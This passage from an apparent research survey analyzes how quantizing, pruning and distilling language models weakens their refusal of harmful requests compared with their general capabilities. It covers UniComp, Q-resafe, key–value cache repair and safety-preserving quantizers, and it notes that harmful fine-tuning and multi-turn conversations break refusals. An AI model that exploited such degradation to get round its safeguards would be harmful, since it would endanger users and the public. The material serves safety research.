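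The abstract lists instruction phrasing, language and answer format as key influences on a model's position. Quantization isn't among them, which suggests that its effect is smaller but doesn't show how large it is. The abstract also includes a warning that empty answers look moderate. Under the reconstructed rule, a model that answers at random will typically score within about 2 points of the center on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis. A model badly damaged by compression could therefore seem to have become centrist.

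*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) compares full-precision and quantized versions of one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Prompt wording significantly affected the test's social score in both versions, but it significantly affected the economic score only at full precision (p = 0.00008, against p = 0.19 after quantization). One model of this size is too little evidence for a general claim about how quantization affects political responses.

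There is even less evidence on what models say they prefer. The closest measurement is Masud and Shefa's panda experiment, in which two 4-bit quantization methods moved a preference in opposite directions. The preference was trained into the model for the experiment, so the result doesn't show whether preferences that arise in ordinary training are equally unstable.

### Expressions of distress and leaving a conversation

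A preregistered experiment from August 2026 is designed to test whether quantization changes how a model reacts to unpleasant conversations. As of August 10, data collection had not begun, so there were no results. The plan compares Qwen3-4B at 16 bits with round-to-nearest versions at 8, 4 and 3 bits. In 154 scenarios, the model can use a tool to end the conversation, and the main outcome is how often it does so because of refusal or aversion rather than because the task is finished or impossible. In another 60 scenarios, the user rejects the model's work six times in a row, and a judge model rates the frustration in the tested model's replies from 0 to 10. Each version goes through every scenario ten times.

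The plan includes no prediction about the direction of the effect because earlier studies of quantization had conflicting results. A judge might mistake incoherent text for a sign of distress, especially at 3 bits, so the researcher will discard empty or endlessly repeating replies. The researcher will also leave a version out of the main analysis if its perplexity exceeds 1.5 times the original's or more than 10% of its replies are unusable.

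The experiment may miss modest effects. By the plan's calculation, it has an 80% chance of detecting a 12.7-point change in the exit rate, which is larger than either of the main refusal shifts that Kaya measured at 4 bits (6.2 and 10.3 points). A null result would therefore not rule out a change of similar size to those shifts. The plan includes SmolLM3-3B to check that the tests can detect a change, but that model became less safe under AWQ, and the experiment uses round-to-nearest, which may not have the same effect.

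The experiment can measure whether rounding changes how often a model leaves a conversation or writes frustrated replies. It can't determine whether the model feels anything, because an increase or a decrease would be compatible with either answer. Rounding might make a model write about frustration less often without altering whatever internal state, if any, goes with such writing. Measurements of internal activations, planned for a later stage, could show whether activations and behavior change together.

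## Whether safety behaviors fail before general capabilities

Nine of Kadadekar's builds refused less often while the quality of their ordinary answers held steady, and Mistral-7B refused less often with a 4-bit cache while its perplexity hardly changed. Safety seems to fail first in both cases. But von Rad and colleagues' pruned Llama-3.1-8B lost three quarters of its math score, and its safety score didn't fall. These results can all be correct, because "before" has more than one meaning and the studies compare safety with different abilities.

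### Two meanings of "before"

At a single level of compression, safety has failed before a capability if safety's retention is lower than the capability's. Across a series of levels, safety fails first if its retention drops below some threshold $\tau$ at a milder level of compression than the capability's does.

Both definitions can give any answer for the same model. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) quantized Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ and measured its accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K. The table shows how much of each accuracy score the model retained, next to invented figures for refusal.

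| Bits | MMLU retention (%) | GSM8K retention (%) | Refusal retention, invented (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 97 | 90 | 93 |
| 3 | 77 | 18 | 82 |
| 2 | 38 | 2 | 10 |

Whether refusal or MMLU fails first depends on how large a drop counts as failure. At 4 bits, refusal retains 93% of its original score and MMLU retains 97%, but at 3 bits refusal retains 82% and MMLU only 77%. If failure means falling below 95%, refusal fails at 4 bits and MMLU at 3. With a threshold of 90%, both fail at 3 bits. With a threshold of 80%, MMLU fails at 3 bits and refusal only at 2.

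Thresholds also work badly if a score doesn't fall steadily, and *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that refusal doesn't always do so under quantization. A build's score could drop below the threshold at 5 bits and rise above it again at 4, in which case the first drop may have been chance. A chance drop is less likely to be counted if the score must also stay below the threshold at every stronger level of quantization.

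The order can also depend on whether a study counts successes or failures. Suppose a model's refusal rate on harmful requests falls from 99% to 90% while its accuracy on a capability test falls from 60% to 50%. Refusal has fallen by 9% of its original rate and accuracy by 17%, so by this measure accuracy has failed first. But the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse has risen tenfold, from 1% to 10%, while its share of wrong answers has risen by only a quarter, from 40% to 50%. A study that reports attack success rates can therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that reports refusal rates.

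The last choice is which capability to compare safety with. Perplexity alone is a poor measure of capabilities in general. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) found that versions of one small Qwen3 model with 1.2 to 1.5 times the original's perplexity retained from about half to nearly all of one specific ability.

### Subtracting the score for guessing

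Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured how much points for guessing inflate retention. They removed whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights and tested six capabilities, counting refusal as one of them. They calculated retention both in the ordinary way and with the chance score $\kappa$ subtracted:

$$r' = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pruned}} - \kappa}{s_{\text{original}} - \kappa},$$

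where $s$ is a model's score on a test. For MMLU, $\kappa$ is 25%. The safety score is the average of two rates on XSTest prompts, the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. A model that never refuses anything scores 0% on one and 100% on the other, so $\kappa$ is 50%. The other tests give nothing for guessing.

| Model | Math (%) | Instruction following (%) | Safety, ordinary (%) | Safety, corrected (%) | Knowledge, ordinary (%) | Knowledge, corrected (%) |
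| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 43 | 75 | 39 | 76 | −5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 20 | 80 | 37 | 57 | 24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6 | 33 | 77 | 29 | 87 | 68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 2 | 66 | 85 | 64 | 72 | 9 |

Safety outlasts instruction following in all four models when measured by ordinary retention. After the correction, it does so only in Qwen and falls 2 to 4 points behind in the other three. Each score has an error of about 10 points, so those three are effectively ties. Safety also seems to outlast knowledge in three of the four models after the correction, but Llama and OLMo scored only 7 and 11 points above chance on MMLU before pruning, so they had little measurable knowledge to lose.

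Dhoka and colleagues also measured how similar the order of loss was across the four models, using a statistic that is 1 when the order is identical. It was 0.92 with ordinary retention and 0.62 with the correction. The evidence is firmer that math and function calling (writing correct commands for other software) collapsed in every model, and that safety clearly outlasted both in these small models.

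Removing only four of Qwen's 28 layers left function calling at 0% and math at 1%. Llama with one layer removed kept at least 75% of everything except math, which fell to 35%. Because math is so sensitive to layer removal, a study that compares safety with math will tend to find that safety lasts longer.

### Seven methods on two models

UniComp, a comparison by von Rad and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to measure safety and capability in the same compressed models. They applied seven methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, producing 17 compressed models. Wanda and SparseGPT prune half the weights, either with no fixed pattern or in the 2:4 pattern. AWQ and GPTQ round weights to 4 bits, and SmoothQuant rounds both weights and activations to 8. The two distillation methods are Minitron and Low-Rank Clone, which combines distillation with a softer form of pruning.

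The researchers tested the builds on more than 40 datasets and combined the results into 13 measures: four of performance, six of reliability and three of efficiency. Knowledge is the average retention on six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Reasoning is the average on two math tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The reliability tests, including those for safety, come from the TrustLLM benchmark.

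The table gives retention for knowledge, reasoning and safety in that order.

| Build | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanda, 50% | 84 / 40 / 101 | 90 / 79 / 77 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61 / 31 / 96 | 83 / 51 / 89 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 86 / 48 / 101 | 93 / 76 / 78 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68 / 30 / 99 | 85 / 47 / 92 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 100 / 87 / 98 | 99 / 95 / 93 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 100 / 81 / 84 | 99 / 99 / 87 |
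| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97 / 88 / 102 | 100 / 97 / 96 |
| Minitron-Depth | 92 / 47 / 86 | – |
| Minitron-Width | 95 / 61 / 84 | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | 92 / 57 / 72 |

With Wanda at 50%, Llama lost much of its reasoning score and none of its safety score, while Qwen's safety fell slightly further than its reasoning and much further than its knowledge. Across all 17 builds, safety had the highest retention of the three in seven and the lowest in four, all of them Qwen builds. In the other six, including the GPTQ build of Llama, safety held up worse than knowledge but better than reasoning, so a researcher could report that safety failed before or after general capabilities by choosing the benchmark.

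Correct guesses also inflate some of the capability retention figures. The Llama build pruned with Wanda kept only 25% of its original score on each of the two math tests. Its overall reasoning retention is 40% because it kept 70% of its score on GPQA-Diamond, but it scored only 23.3% on that test, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Subtracting the chance scores would also lower this build's knowledge retention from 84% to about 74%.

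Calibration data can also change which abilities fail first. When von Rad and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on math and science questions instead of web text, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 37% to 55%. The same change with AWQ on Qwen reversed the usual pattern, and knowledge failed before reasoning. Accuracy on HellaSwag, one of the knowledge tests, fell from 80% to 55%, while GSM8K hardly changed (87% to 85%).

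Model size probably matters too. After Wanda pruning removed half their weights, Qwen3 models kept 12% of their GSM8K score at 0.6 billion parameters, 68% at 4 billion and 88% at 14 billion. UniComp has no safety scores for these models. If the effect of pruning on refusal varies less with model size than its effect on math, safety could fail after math in small models but before it in large ones.

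### What the safety score combines

UniComp's safety score is the average retention on three tests, which measure resistance to 1,300 jailbreaks, refusal of direct requests for misuse, and over-refusal. On XSTest, the over-refusal test, a model scores higher when it refuses fewer harmless requests. A compressed model that refuses fewer requests of every kind therefore loses points on misuse and gains them on XSTest.

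| Model and build | Jailbreaks resisted (%) | XSTest score (%) | Misuse requests refused (%) | Safety retention (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, original | 87.0 | 57.0 | 87.0 | 100 |
| Llama, Wanda 50% | 91.0 | 61.5 | 77.9 | 101 |
| Llama, Wanda 2:4 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 96 |
| Llama, GPTQ | 37.0 | 62.0 | 88.7 | 84 |
| Llama, Minitron-Depth | 87.9 | 66.5 | 36.0 | 86 |
| Qwen, original | 87.0 | 54.0 | 91.0 | 100 |
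| Qwen, Wanda 50% | 35.0 | 51.5 | 85.9 | 77 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 35.0 | 46.5 | 81.2 | 72 |

The Llama build pruned in the 2:4 pattern had a refusal rate on misuse requests 27 points lower than the original's, but its safety retention was still 96%. Even the build with 101% retention had a refusal rate 9 points lower than the original's.

Dhoka and colleagues pruned Qwen2.5-1.5B, then retrained it briefly on data that included no safety examples. Refusals fell from 97% to 50% on unsafe requests and from 51% to 6% on harmless ones. The model kept 99% of its balanced safety score even though its behavior had changed substantially. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the use.

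The jailbreak figures are the least reliable part of UniComp's score. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 jailbreak replies, partly because many of these jailbreaks ask for replies in odd formats, such as text with numbers in place of letters. Some of the figures may also be copying errors. Three Qwen builds made with different methods all resisted exactly 35.00% of jailbreaks, and both original models resisted exactly 86.97%, which is also the original Llama's score on misuse. So many exact ties are unlikely with 1,300 prompts.

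The jailbreak test accounts for most of the large safety losses outside the Minitron builds. Without it, the reversal between Llama and Qwen mostly disappears. After Wanda pruning at 50% sparsity, Llama kept 90% of its original misuse-refusal score and Qwen kept 94%, and both kept less of their knowledge and reasoning scores. Misuse refusal kept a larger share of its original score than knowledge or reasoning did in seven of the eight pruned builds.

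By contrast, the two Minitron builds kept 92% and 95% of the original model's knowledge but only 41% of its refusals of misuse, a smaller share than they kept of its reasoning ability. This is the clearest case in UniComp of refusal failing before general capabilities. It is consistent with the concern that retraining a pruned model on ordinary text restores ability faster than refusal. But it doesn't establish that compression removed the refusals, because the same pattern would appear if the published Minitron models had never had alignment training.

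### Whether capability predicts safety

Von Rad and colleagues also ranked the 17 builds by average performance retention and compared that order with the builds' ranking on each kind of reliability. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.90 for ethics, 0.86 for robustness and 0.73 for truthfulness, but 0.36 for fairness, 0.33 for privacy and −0.04 for safety. They conclude that retained performance is a weak indicator of safety.

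That advice is sound, but a near-zero correlation across 17 builds is weak evidence of no relationship. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.45, which includes moderate correlations in both directions. The builds also come from only two models and share methods, so they amount to fewer than 17 independent cases.

The correlation is about +0.2 within each model, calculated from the paper's tables. Pooling the two models lowers the correlation because most of the Llama builds lost more capability than their Qwen counterparts but kept more of the safety score.

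Combining the three safety tests hides much more. In the same tables, refusal of misuse correlates with performance at +0.83, as strongly as robustness does, while jailbreak resistance correlates at −0.57 and the XSTest score at −0.60. These relationships cancel, so the average is near zero. Builds that lost more ability refused fewer misuse requests and fewer harmless ones, which could mean that they refused less of everything. They also seemed to resist jailbreaks better, perhaps because some could no longer follow the jailbreak or write a usable answer, though errors in the jailbreak figures could also have produced that correlation.

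### What happens at 2 and 3 bits

At very low precision, models can fail in a different way, and it no longer makes sense to ask whether safety behaviors or general capabilities fail first. Zhou and colleagues found two types of failure by studying simple facts, such as the capital of a country, for which they could follow the answer through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

In *signal degradation*, typical of 4-bit quantization, the model still works in the same way but less precisely. When the 4-bit model got a fact wrong, the right answer was usually still among its top five. The signal for the right answer appeared in the middle and late layers, as in the original model, but was too weak to rank it first. Replacing a few early activations with the original model's often restored the right answer.

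In *computation collapse*, seen at 2 bits, the layers stop working. The right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and no layer showed a signal for it. Correct activations from the original model no longer helped, because the 2-bit layers couldn't pass them on. The rounding error also overlapped more with the main directions that the model uses to carry information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap rose from about 0.3 at 4 bits, much like that of random noise, to about 0.8 at 2 bits, so the error directly distorted the signal.

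The damage from 2-bit quantization starts in the early layers. Zhou and colleagues tested a 32-layer model on facts that both the original and its 4-bit version recalled correctly, and quantized only the first few layers to 2 bits. Accuracy fell from 100% to 42% with two layers quantized, and to 2.5% with six.

The two types also differ in whether they can be repaired without training. In 4-bit Llama, keeping the first two layers at 8 bits and amplifying the output of the most confident layer recovered 75% of the lost facts. Similar repairs recovered 64% to 81% in three other models, but no comparable repair worked at 2 bits.

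At 3 bits, the model was still in the first state by these measures, but its GSM8K score had already dropped from 57% to 10%, so a large loss on a long task is not evidence of collapse. Zhou and colleagues point out that 2-bit precision does not itself cause collapse. In Kharinaev and colleagues' audit, a 2-bit version of the same Llama model, made with the more sophisticated AQLM method, still gave safe replies to 89% of dangerous prompts.

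Asking whether safety or capability declines faster makes sense if both decline gradually, but after a collapse the model can no longer do anything that requires language. On math problems, Zhou and colleagues' 2-bit model wrote meaningless numbers and repeated itself, often until it reached the length limit. After such a collapse, the reported refusal rate depends on whether the study's scorer counts nonsense as safe, as it does for heavily pruned models.

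### Separating refusals from nonsense

*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can change a result. The researchers compressed LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a chat model that also takes images, and tested it on 420 harmful inputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 sorted the replies into coherent refusals, incoherent text and coherent harmful answers. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

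| Build | Coherent refusal (%) | Incoherent (%) | Harmful answer (%) | Refusals among coherent replies (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 39.0 | 0.0 | 61.0 | 39 |
| Wanda, 10% | 37.0 | 1.4 | 61.6 | 38 |
| Wanda, 20% | 35.6 | 2.1 | 62.3 | 36 |
| Wanda, 30% | 31.7 | 3.8 | 64.4 | 33 |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.1 | 28 |
| NF4, 4 bits | 33.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 | 35 |

The model pruned to 50% refused only 22% of the harmful inputs, down from 39%. It still gave the fewest harmful answers in the table, but only because more than a fifth of its replies were nonsense. Among coherent replies, refusals fell at every step.

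Leaving out incoherent replies makes the refusal rate uncertain, because nobody knows whether the model would have refused those prompts. At 50% sparsity, the rate would be 22% if it would have refused none of them and 44%, above the original model's rate, if it would have refused all of them. The 28% in the table is accurate only if the model breaks down equally often on prompts it would refuse and prompts it would answer. At 30% sparsity, the range is 32% to 36%, so the conclusion that refusal fell is much safer there. Comparisons of safety with capability are most informative at compression levels where nearly all replies are still coherent.

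### A fair test

No study has compared safety with capability on equal terms. The main obstacle is that the tasks differ in difficulty. If rounding has a 1% chance of spoiling each token and one spoiled token ruins an answer, a one-token decision to refuse stays intact 99% of the time, and a 100-token math solution only 37% of the time. Math would then fail long before refusal even if rounding affected both in the same way. Decision margins can also differ between the two kinds of question.

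Researchers could control for both by choosing harmful requests and capability questions that the original model decides in equally few tokens and by similar margins. If refusals still broke more often than the matched answers, safety would be more fragile in itself. People don't send matched prompts, so a study should also report results for ordinary prompts to show which fails first in practice. Elluru and colleagues' benchmark uses a different kind of matching, pairing each harmful input with a similar harmless one. This can show whether a model has stopped recognizing harm or just refuses less in general.

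The test also needs several levels of compression, such as 8, 6, 5, 4 and 3 bits, with thresholds for failure chosen in advance. Plotting the whole curve for each behavior would show whether the order in which behaviors fail depends on the threshold. At each level, researchers should classify replies to harmful and harmless prompts as refusals, answers or nonsense, and report the refusal rate for each type of prompt separately.

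Finally, every comparison should run the same prompts on the original and compressed builds and count the prompts on which the result changes, because the average score can stay the same even when many individual results change. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) show that if two models both score $\alpha$, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between $\max(0, 2\alpha - 1)$ and $\alpha$. For two models that score 60%, that range is 20% to 60%.

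Their experiments also show how such a comparison can go wrong. They tested four models from 8 bits down to 2 and report a "flip rate" of 31.8% in their most consistent case, a 6-bit build of Mistral-7B. But that figure counts every question that the original and the build didn't both get right, including those that both got wrong. The original scored 80.8%, the build scored 71.0%, and both were right on 68.2% of the questions. So 12.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, which makes the real flip rate 15.4%.

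Even that is probably too high. Mistral's perplexity rose from 5.54 to 6.98 at 8 bits, where rounding normally changes almost nothing, but was only slightly higher, at 7.06, in a 4-bit build. The researchers probably tested the original model under different conditions from the quantized ones, a problem that may also affect Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds.

The number of prompts limits how small a difference a paired test can detect. If a build loses 30 of 300 refusals and 15 of 300 matched capability answers, the difference is 5 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 9. Refusal has probably failed first in that build, but it may not in another build with different rounding errors. Dhoka and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared ways of retraining pruned models. Four improvements were significant when they accounted only for the choice of test questions, but only one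 remained significant when they also accounted for variation between training runs. A claim about quantization or pruning in general therefore needs many builds from many models, with each build counted as one observation.

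## Methods that preserve safety during compression

Researchers have tried to preserve or restore refusals by retraining the compressed model, changing what the quantizer is optimized to preserve, keeping some weights or layers at 16 bits, and strengthening refusals before quantization. A method that restores lost refusals also tests an explanation of why the model lost them.

### Retraining a build to imitate the original

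*Q-resafe* quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct and measured how many AdvBench requests each version carried out. Before quantization, Llama carried out 0.3%. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA trained the model on harmless conversations while quantizing it. LLM-QAT trains all the weights, while QLoRA freezes the quantized weights and trains small additions to them.

| Precision | AQLM (%) | LLM-QAT (%) | QLoRA (%) | Q-resafe (%) |
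| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 bits | 17.1 | 15.1 | 41.7 | 1.6 |
| 4 bits | 18.5 | 16.9 | 42.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 bits | 28.6 | 25.4 | 67.3 | 5.9 |
| 2 bits | 40.1 | 36.9 | 82.0 | 12.4 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 made almost no difference, so the extra training probably caused most of the damage at those precisions. A full-precision copy trained on the same conversations would settle this, but the study doesn't report one. It does report that training the full-precision Llama on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate to 50.0%. The 4-bit versions reached 71% to 85% with the same data, so quantization seems to add to the damage.

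The figure for AWQ, which involves no training, needs a different baseline. The study compares the 4-bit build's 42.4% with the original's 0.3%, but the researchers tested the AWQ build with altered sampling settings. Under those settings the original carried out 25.1%, so the increase is about 17 points rather than 42.

The repair starts by having the original model and the quantized build answer the same prompts. Training then teaches the build to prefer the original's reply, $y_w$, to its own, $y_l$:

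$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the compressed model under repair gives a reply, $\pi_0$ is that probability before the repair, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, doubling the probability of the original model's reply and halving that of the compressed model's own reply lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.22.

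The repair changes only the weights with the highest scores, by default the top 60%. A weight's score is the absolute value of the product of the weight and its loss gradient, which estimates how much removing the weight would change the loss. Changing the top 60% reduced attack success from 42.2% to 1.8%. Changing every weight reduced it to 1.6%, while changing the top 20% reduced it only to 13.9%.

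Selecting weights therefore saves time but doesn't explain the recovery. In another comparison, preference training brought the rate to 2.4% with or without selection, and selection cut training from 3.8 to 1.2 GPU-hours. Ordinary training on example replies left the rate at 26.9%. The researchers didn't try a random 60% of the weights, so the scores used to select weights may add little.

The main repair used harmless conversations as prompts. Training on harmless data weakened refusal in the distillation experiments but restored it here. A likely reason is that the compressed model learned from the original model's replies. As in subliminal learning, training on those replies could move the compressed model back toward the original regardless of their subject, although preference training isn't quite imitation.

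The study measured usefulness with two helpfulness tests, neither designed to detect over-refusal. It also didn't test the repaired builds against the many kinds of disguised jailbreak in use. If the extra training caused most of the damage, quantizing the aligned model without that training may be simpler than repairing it afterward.

### Changing what the quantizer preserves

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, a later version of their paper on alignment-aware quantization, build safety into the quantizer's goal. They start from OSTQuant, which rotates and rescales the numbers in each layer before rounding. These changes cancel out at full precision but make the numbers easier to round. OSTQuant chooses them so that the build's predictions stay close to the aligned model's. Wee and colleagues also push the predictions away from those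 of the base model, which has had no alignment training:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, p_{\text{build}}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p_{\text{build}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the section on distillation, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. To keep the optimization stable, the first term covers only the 500 tokens to which the aligned model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers only the 500 on which the aligned and base models differ most.

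Minimizing this loss can change the aligned model's behavior as well as preserve it. Suppose the aligned model refuses a request 80% of the time and the base model refuses it 40% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the loss is lowest when the compressed model refuses 90% of the time, more often than the aligned model. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the setting in the main experiments, the loss keeps falling as refusal approaches 100%. The paper's appendix argues that with $\alpha = 1$ the best compressed model matches the aligned model exactly, but in this example the loss has no minimum. Training was also unstable in the experiments with $\alpha = 1$ and all tokens included, where perplexity rose to 69,031.

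In practice, the rotations and the rounding grid limit how far the build can move. These are the SafetyBench scores with both weights and activations at 4 bits:

| Model | Full precision (%) | OSTQuant (%) | With the push (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

The push recovered half of the loss in Llama-3.1-8B but only a tenth in Qwen2-7B. The Llama-3.1 result is probably somewhat inflated, because Wee and colleagues chose their settings using that model's SafetyBench scores. The score ranged from 58.1% to 60.1% across five values of $\alpha$. Matching the aligned model on all tokens, without any push, gave 58.0%.

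The method adds little time, taking 26 minutes for a 7-billion-weight model instead of 22, but it needs the base model, which developers don't always release. The calibration text was 128 samples of Wikipedia, so the method acts on every difference between the base and aligned models, not just on refusal. Over-refusal is a particular concern because the loss rewards overshooting. Wee and colleagues also report that, for Qwen2-7B, the method had the lowest attack success rate on AdvBench of those they compared. They didn't test quantized models with more bits.

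### Keeping chosen weights at 16 bits

If refusal depends on a small set of weights, leaving those unrounded should protect it. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested this by scoring each weight as

$$S = I_{\text{safe}} - \beta\, I_{\text{general}},$$

where $I$ is the average squared gradient of the loss on a set of examples. A large $I$ means that small changes to the weight greatly affect the loss. The safety examples come from AdvBench and the general ones from a set of ordinary instructions. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and quantize the rest with AWQ.

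Protecting 60% of the weights makes the model larger than an ordinary 8-bit build. The protected weights use 16 bits and the rest use 4, so the average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, before counting the space needed to record which weights are protected. The table compares builds of Llama-3.1-8B by the share of safe replies to harmful requests in three languages. LLM.int8() is a standard 8-bit method.

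| Build | Bits per weight | English (%) | Korean (%) | Arabic (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision | 16 | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| LLM.int8() | 8 | 83.1 | 13.3 | 28.3 |
| AWQ | 4 | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| AWQ, 60% protected | 11.2 | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |

The gains in Korean and Arabic are too large for protection to explain. Leaving weights unrounded should make a build behave more like the original, but the original gave safe replies to only 15.2% of the Korean requests and the protected build to 66.1%. Rounding errors in the other 40% of the weights could have made it refuse more often, but in Kaya's experiments even doubling the rounding error shifted compliance by only 18 percentage points.

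Something besides the protected weights probably differed between the builds. When Al Hakim and colleagues protected only 20% of the weights, SafetyBench accuracy was 73.8%, lower than the 75.9% of the AWQ build with no protection. If protection caused the improvement, reducing the protected share from 60% to 20% should have weakened resistance to another set of harmful requests, but attack success fell from 7.3% to 6.7%.

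The protected build may also refuse more requests of every kind in Korean and Arabic, including harmless ones. The study measured general usefulness with AlpacaEval, an English test, so testing harmless requests in those two languages would be a better check. It didn't test adaptive jailbreaks, in which an attacker adjusts the prompt to the model.

Al Hakim and colleagues compared their scores with those from Q-resafe, and neither set was consistently better. With 20% of the weights protected, Q-resafe's scores gave lower attack success on one test (3.4% against 4.8%) and higher on another (9.3% against 6.7%). Protecting a random selection of the same size would show whether either score identifies weights that matter for safety. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a related approach that keeps safety-related neurons at higher precision and moves the trained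 additions in QLoRA models back toward directions associated with safe behavior.

### Repairing the key–value cache

The cache experiments by Xu and colleagues give the best evidence that the location of rounding errors matters. Their repair needs no training and depends on the two measurements described earlier, PCR and the number of sensitive layers. If PCR is low, they keep the sensitive layers at 16 bits, and if it is high, they give each group of 64 channels its own scale. Models with a moderate PCR, or with a high PCR and many sensitive layers, need both changes.

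The table shows the share of AdvBench refusals that turned into compliance.

| Model and cache | No repair (%) | First two layers at 16 bits (%) | A scale for every 64 channels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 90.3 | 1.9 | 88.2 |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 15.2 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 92.0 | 79.2 | 2.7 |

Each repair nearly eliminates the damage in one model and does little in another. A general benefit from using slightly more memory can't explain this reversal. In Qwen, protecting the first four layers by keeping them at 16 bits even worked less well than protecting only the first two.

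Across the eight models with substantial damage, the recommended repairs recovered 52% to 98% of lost refusals. Recovery was 97% on OLMo-2-7B, which belongs to a family that Xu and colleagues had not used to develop the method. The recommendations didn't always follow the published rule. Under that rule, Mistral-7B should have received both repairs because it has many sensitive layers, but the recommended repair was separate scales alone.

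Finding the right repair takes about 35 GPU-minutes, and the repaired cache slows the model by less than 1%. When the repair keeps whole layers at 16 bits, it adds more memory than Xu and colleagues report. Their overhead figures, 7% for Qwen and 47% for Phi-3.5-mini, are the shares of layers that the repair protects (2 of 28 and 15 of 32). A 16-bit layer takes four times as much space as a 4-bit one, so Qwen's cache averages 4.9 bits and grows by 21%. Phi's cache averages 9.1 bits, which makes it three times the size of the 3-bit cache and larger than a plain 8-bit cache.

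For Qwen, the repair is still a good tradeoff. An evenly spaced 8-bit cache broke only 0.2% of its refusals but takes up about 65% more space than the repaired cache. For Phi, using 8 bits throughout would probably be simpler and use fewer resources.

The recovery figures count only refusals that turn into compliance, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. They also come from single requests. In conversations where a user gradually builds trust or switches topics, 75% of refusals failed with the unrepaired 4-bit Qwen cache. Running the same tests on repaired caches would show whether the recovery extends to longer conversations.

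Instructing the model to be safe in the system prompt adds almost no overhead, and it helped with 3- and 4-bit caches. With 2-bit caches, it lowered the share of broken refusals by 35 percentage points in Mistral-7B but raised it by 11 in Qwen.

### Training refusals to withstand rounding

The approach in Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, is to strengthen the model before anyone quantizes it. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training, followed by a short stage that trains it under random disturbances. In that stage, they add a random pattern $v$ to the weights, subtract the same pattern, and compare the safety loss $f$ in the two cases:

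$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v$$

The weights $\theta$ then move opposite to $g$, toward whichever disturbed version had the lower loss. Repeating this with many patterns lowers the average loss near the current weights, so a small disturbance should do less harm.

The table gives attack success on HarmBench according to two automatic judges.

| Judge | Precision | Before (%) | After ordinary training (%) | After both stages (%) |
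| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 16 bits | 10.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16 bits | 8.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4-bit weights | 18.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4-bit weights and activations | 37.0 | 25.0 | 17.7 |

Most of the protection came from ordinary safety training. Quantizing the weights raised attack success, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, by 10.3 points before this training and by only 2.3 points after it. Decision margins may explain the difference. If extra training makes the model favor refusal more strongly, fewer refusals lie close enough to the boundary for rounding to flip them. Measuring the margins would test this directly, but Liu and colleagues didn't do so.

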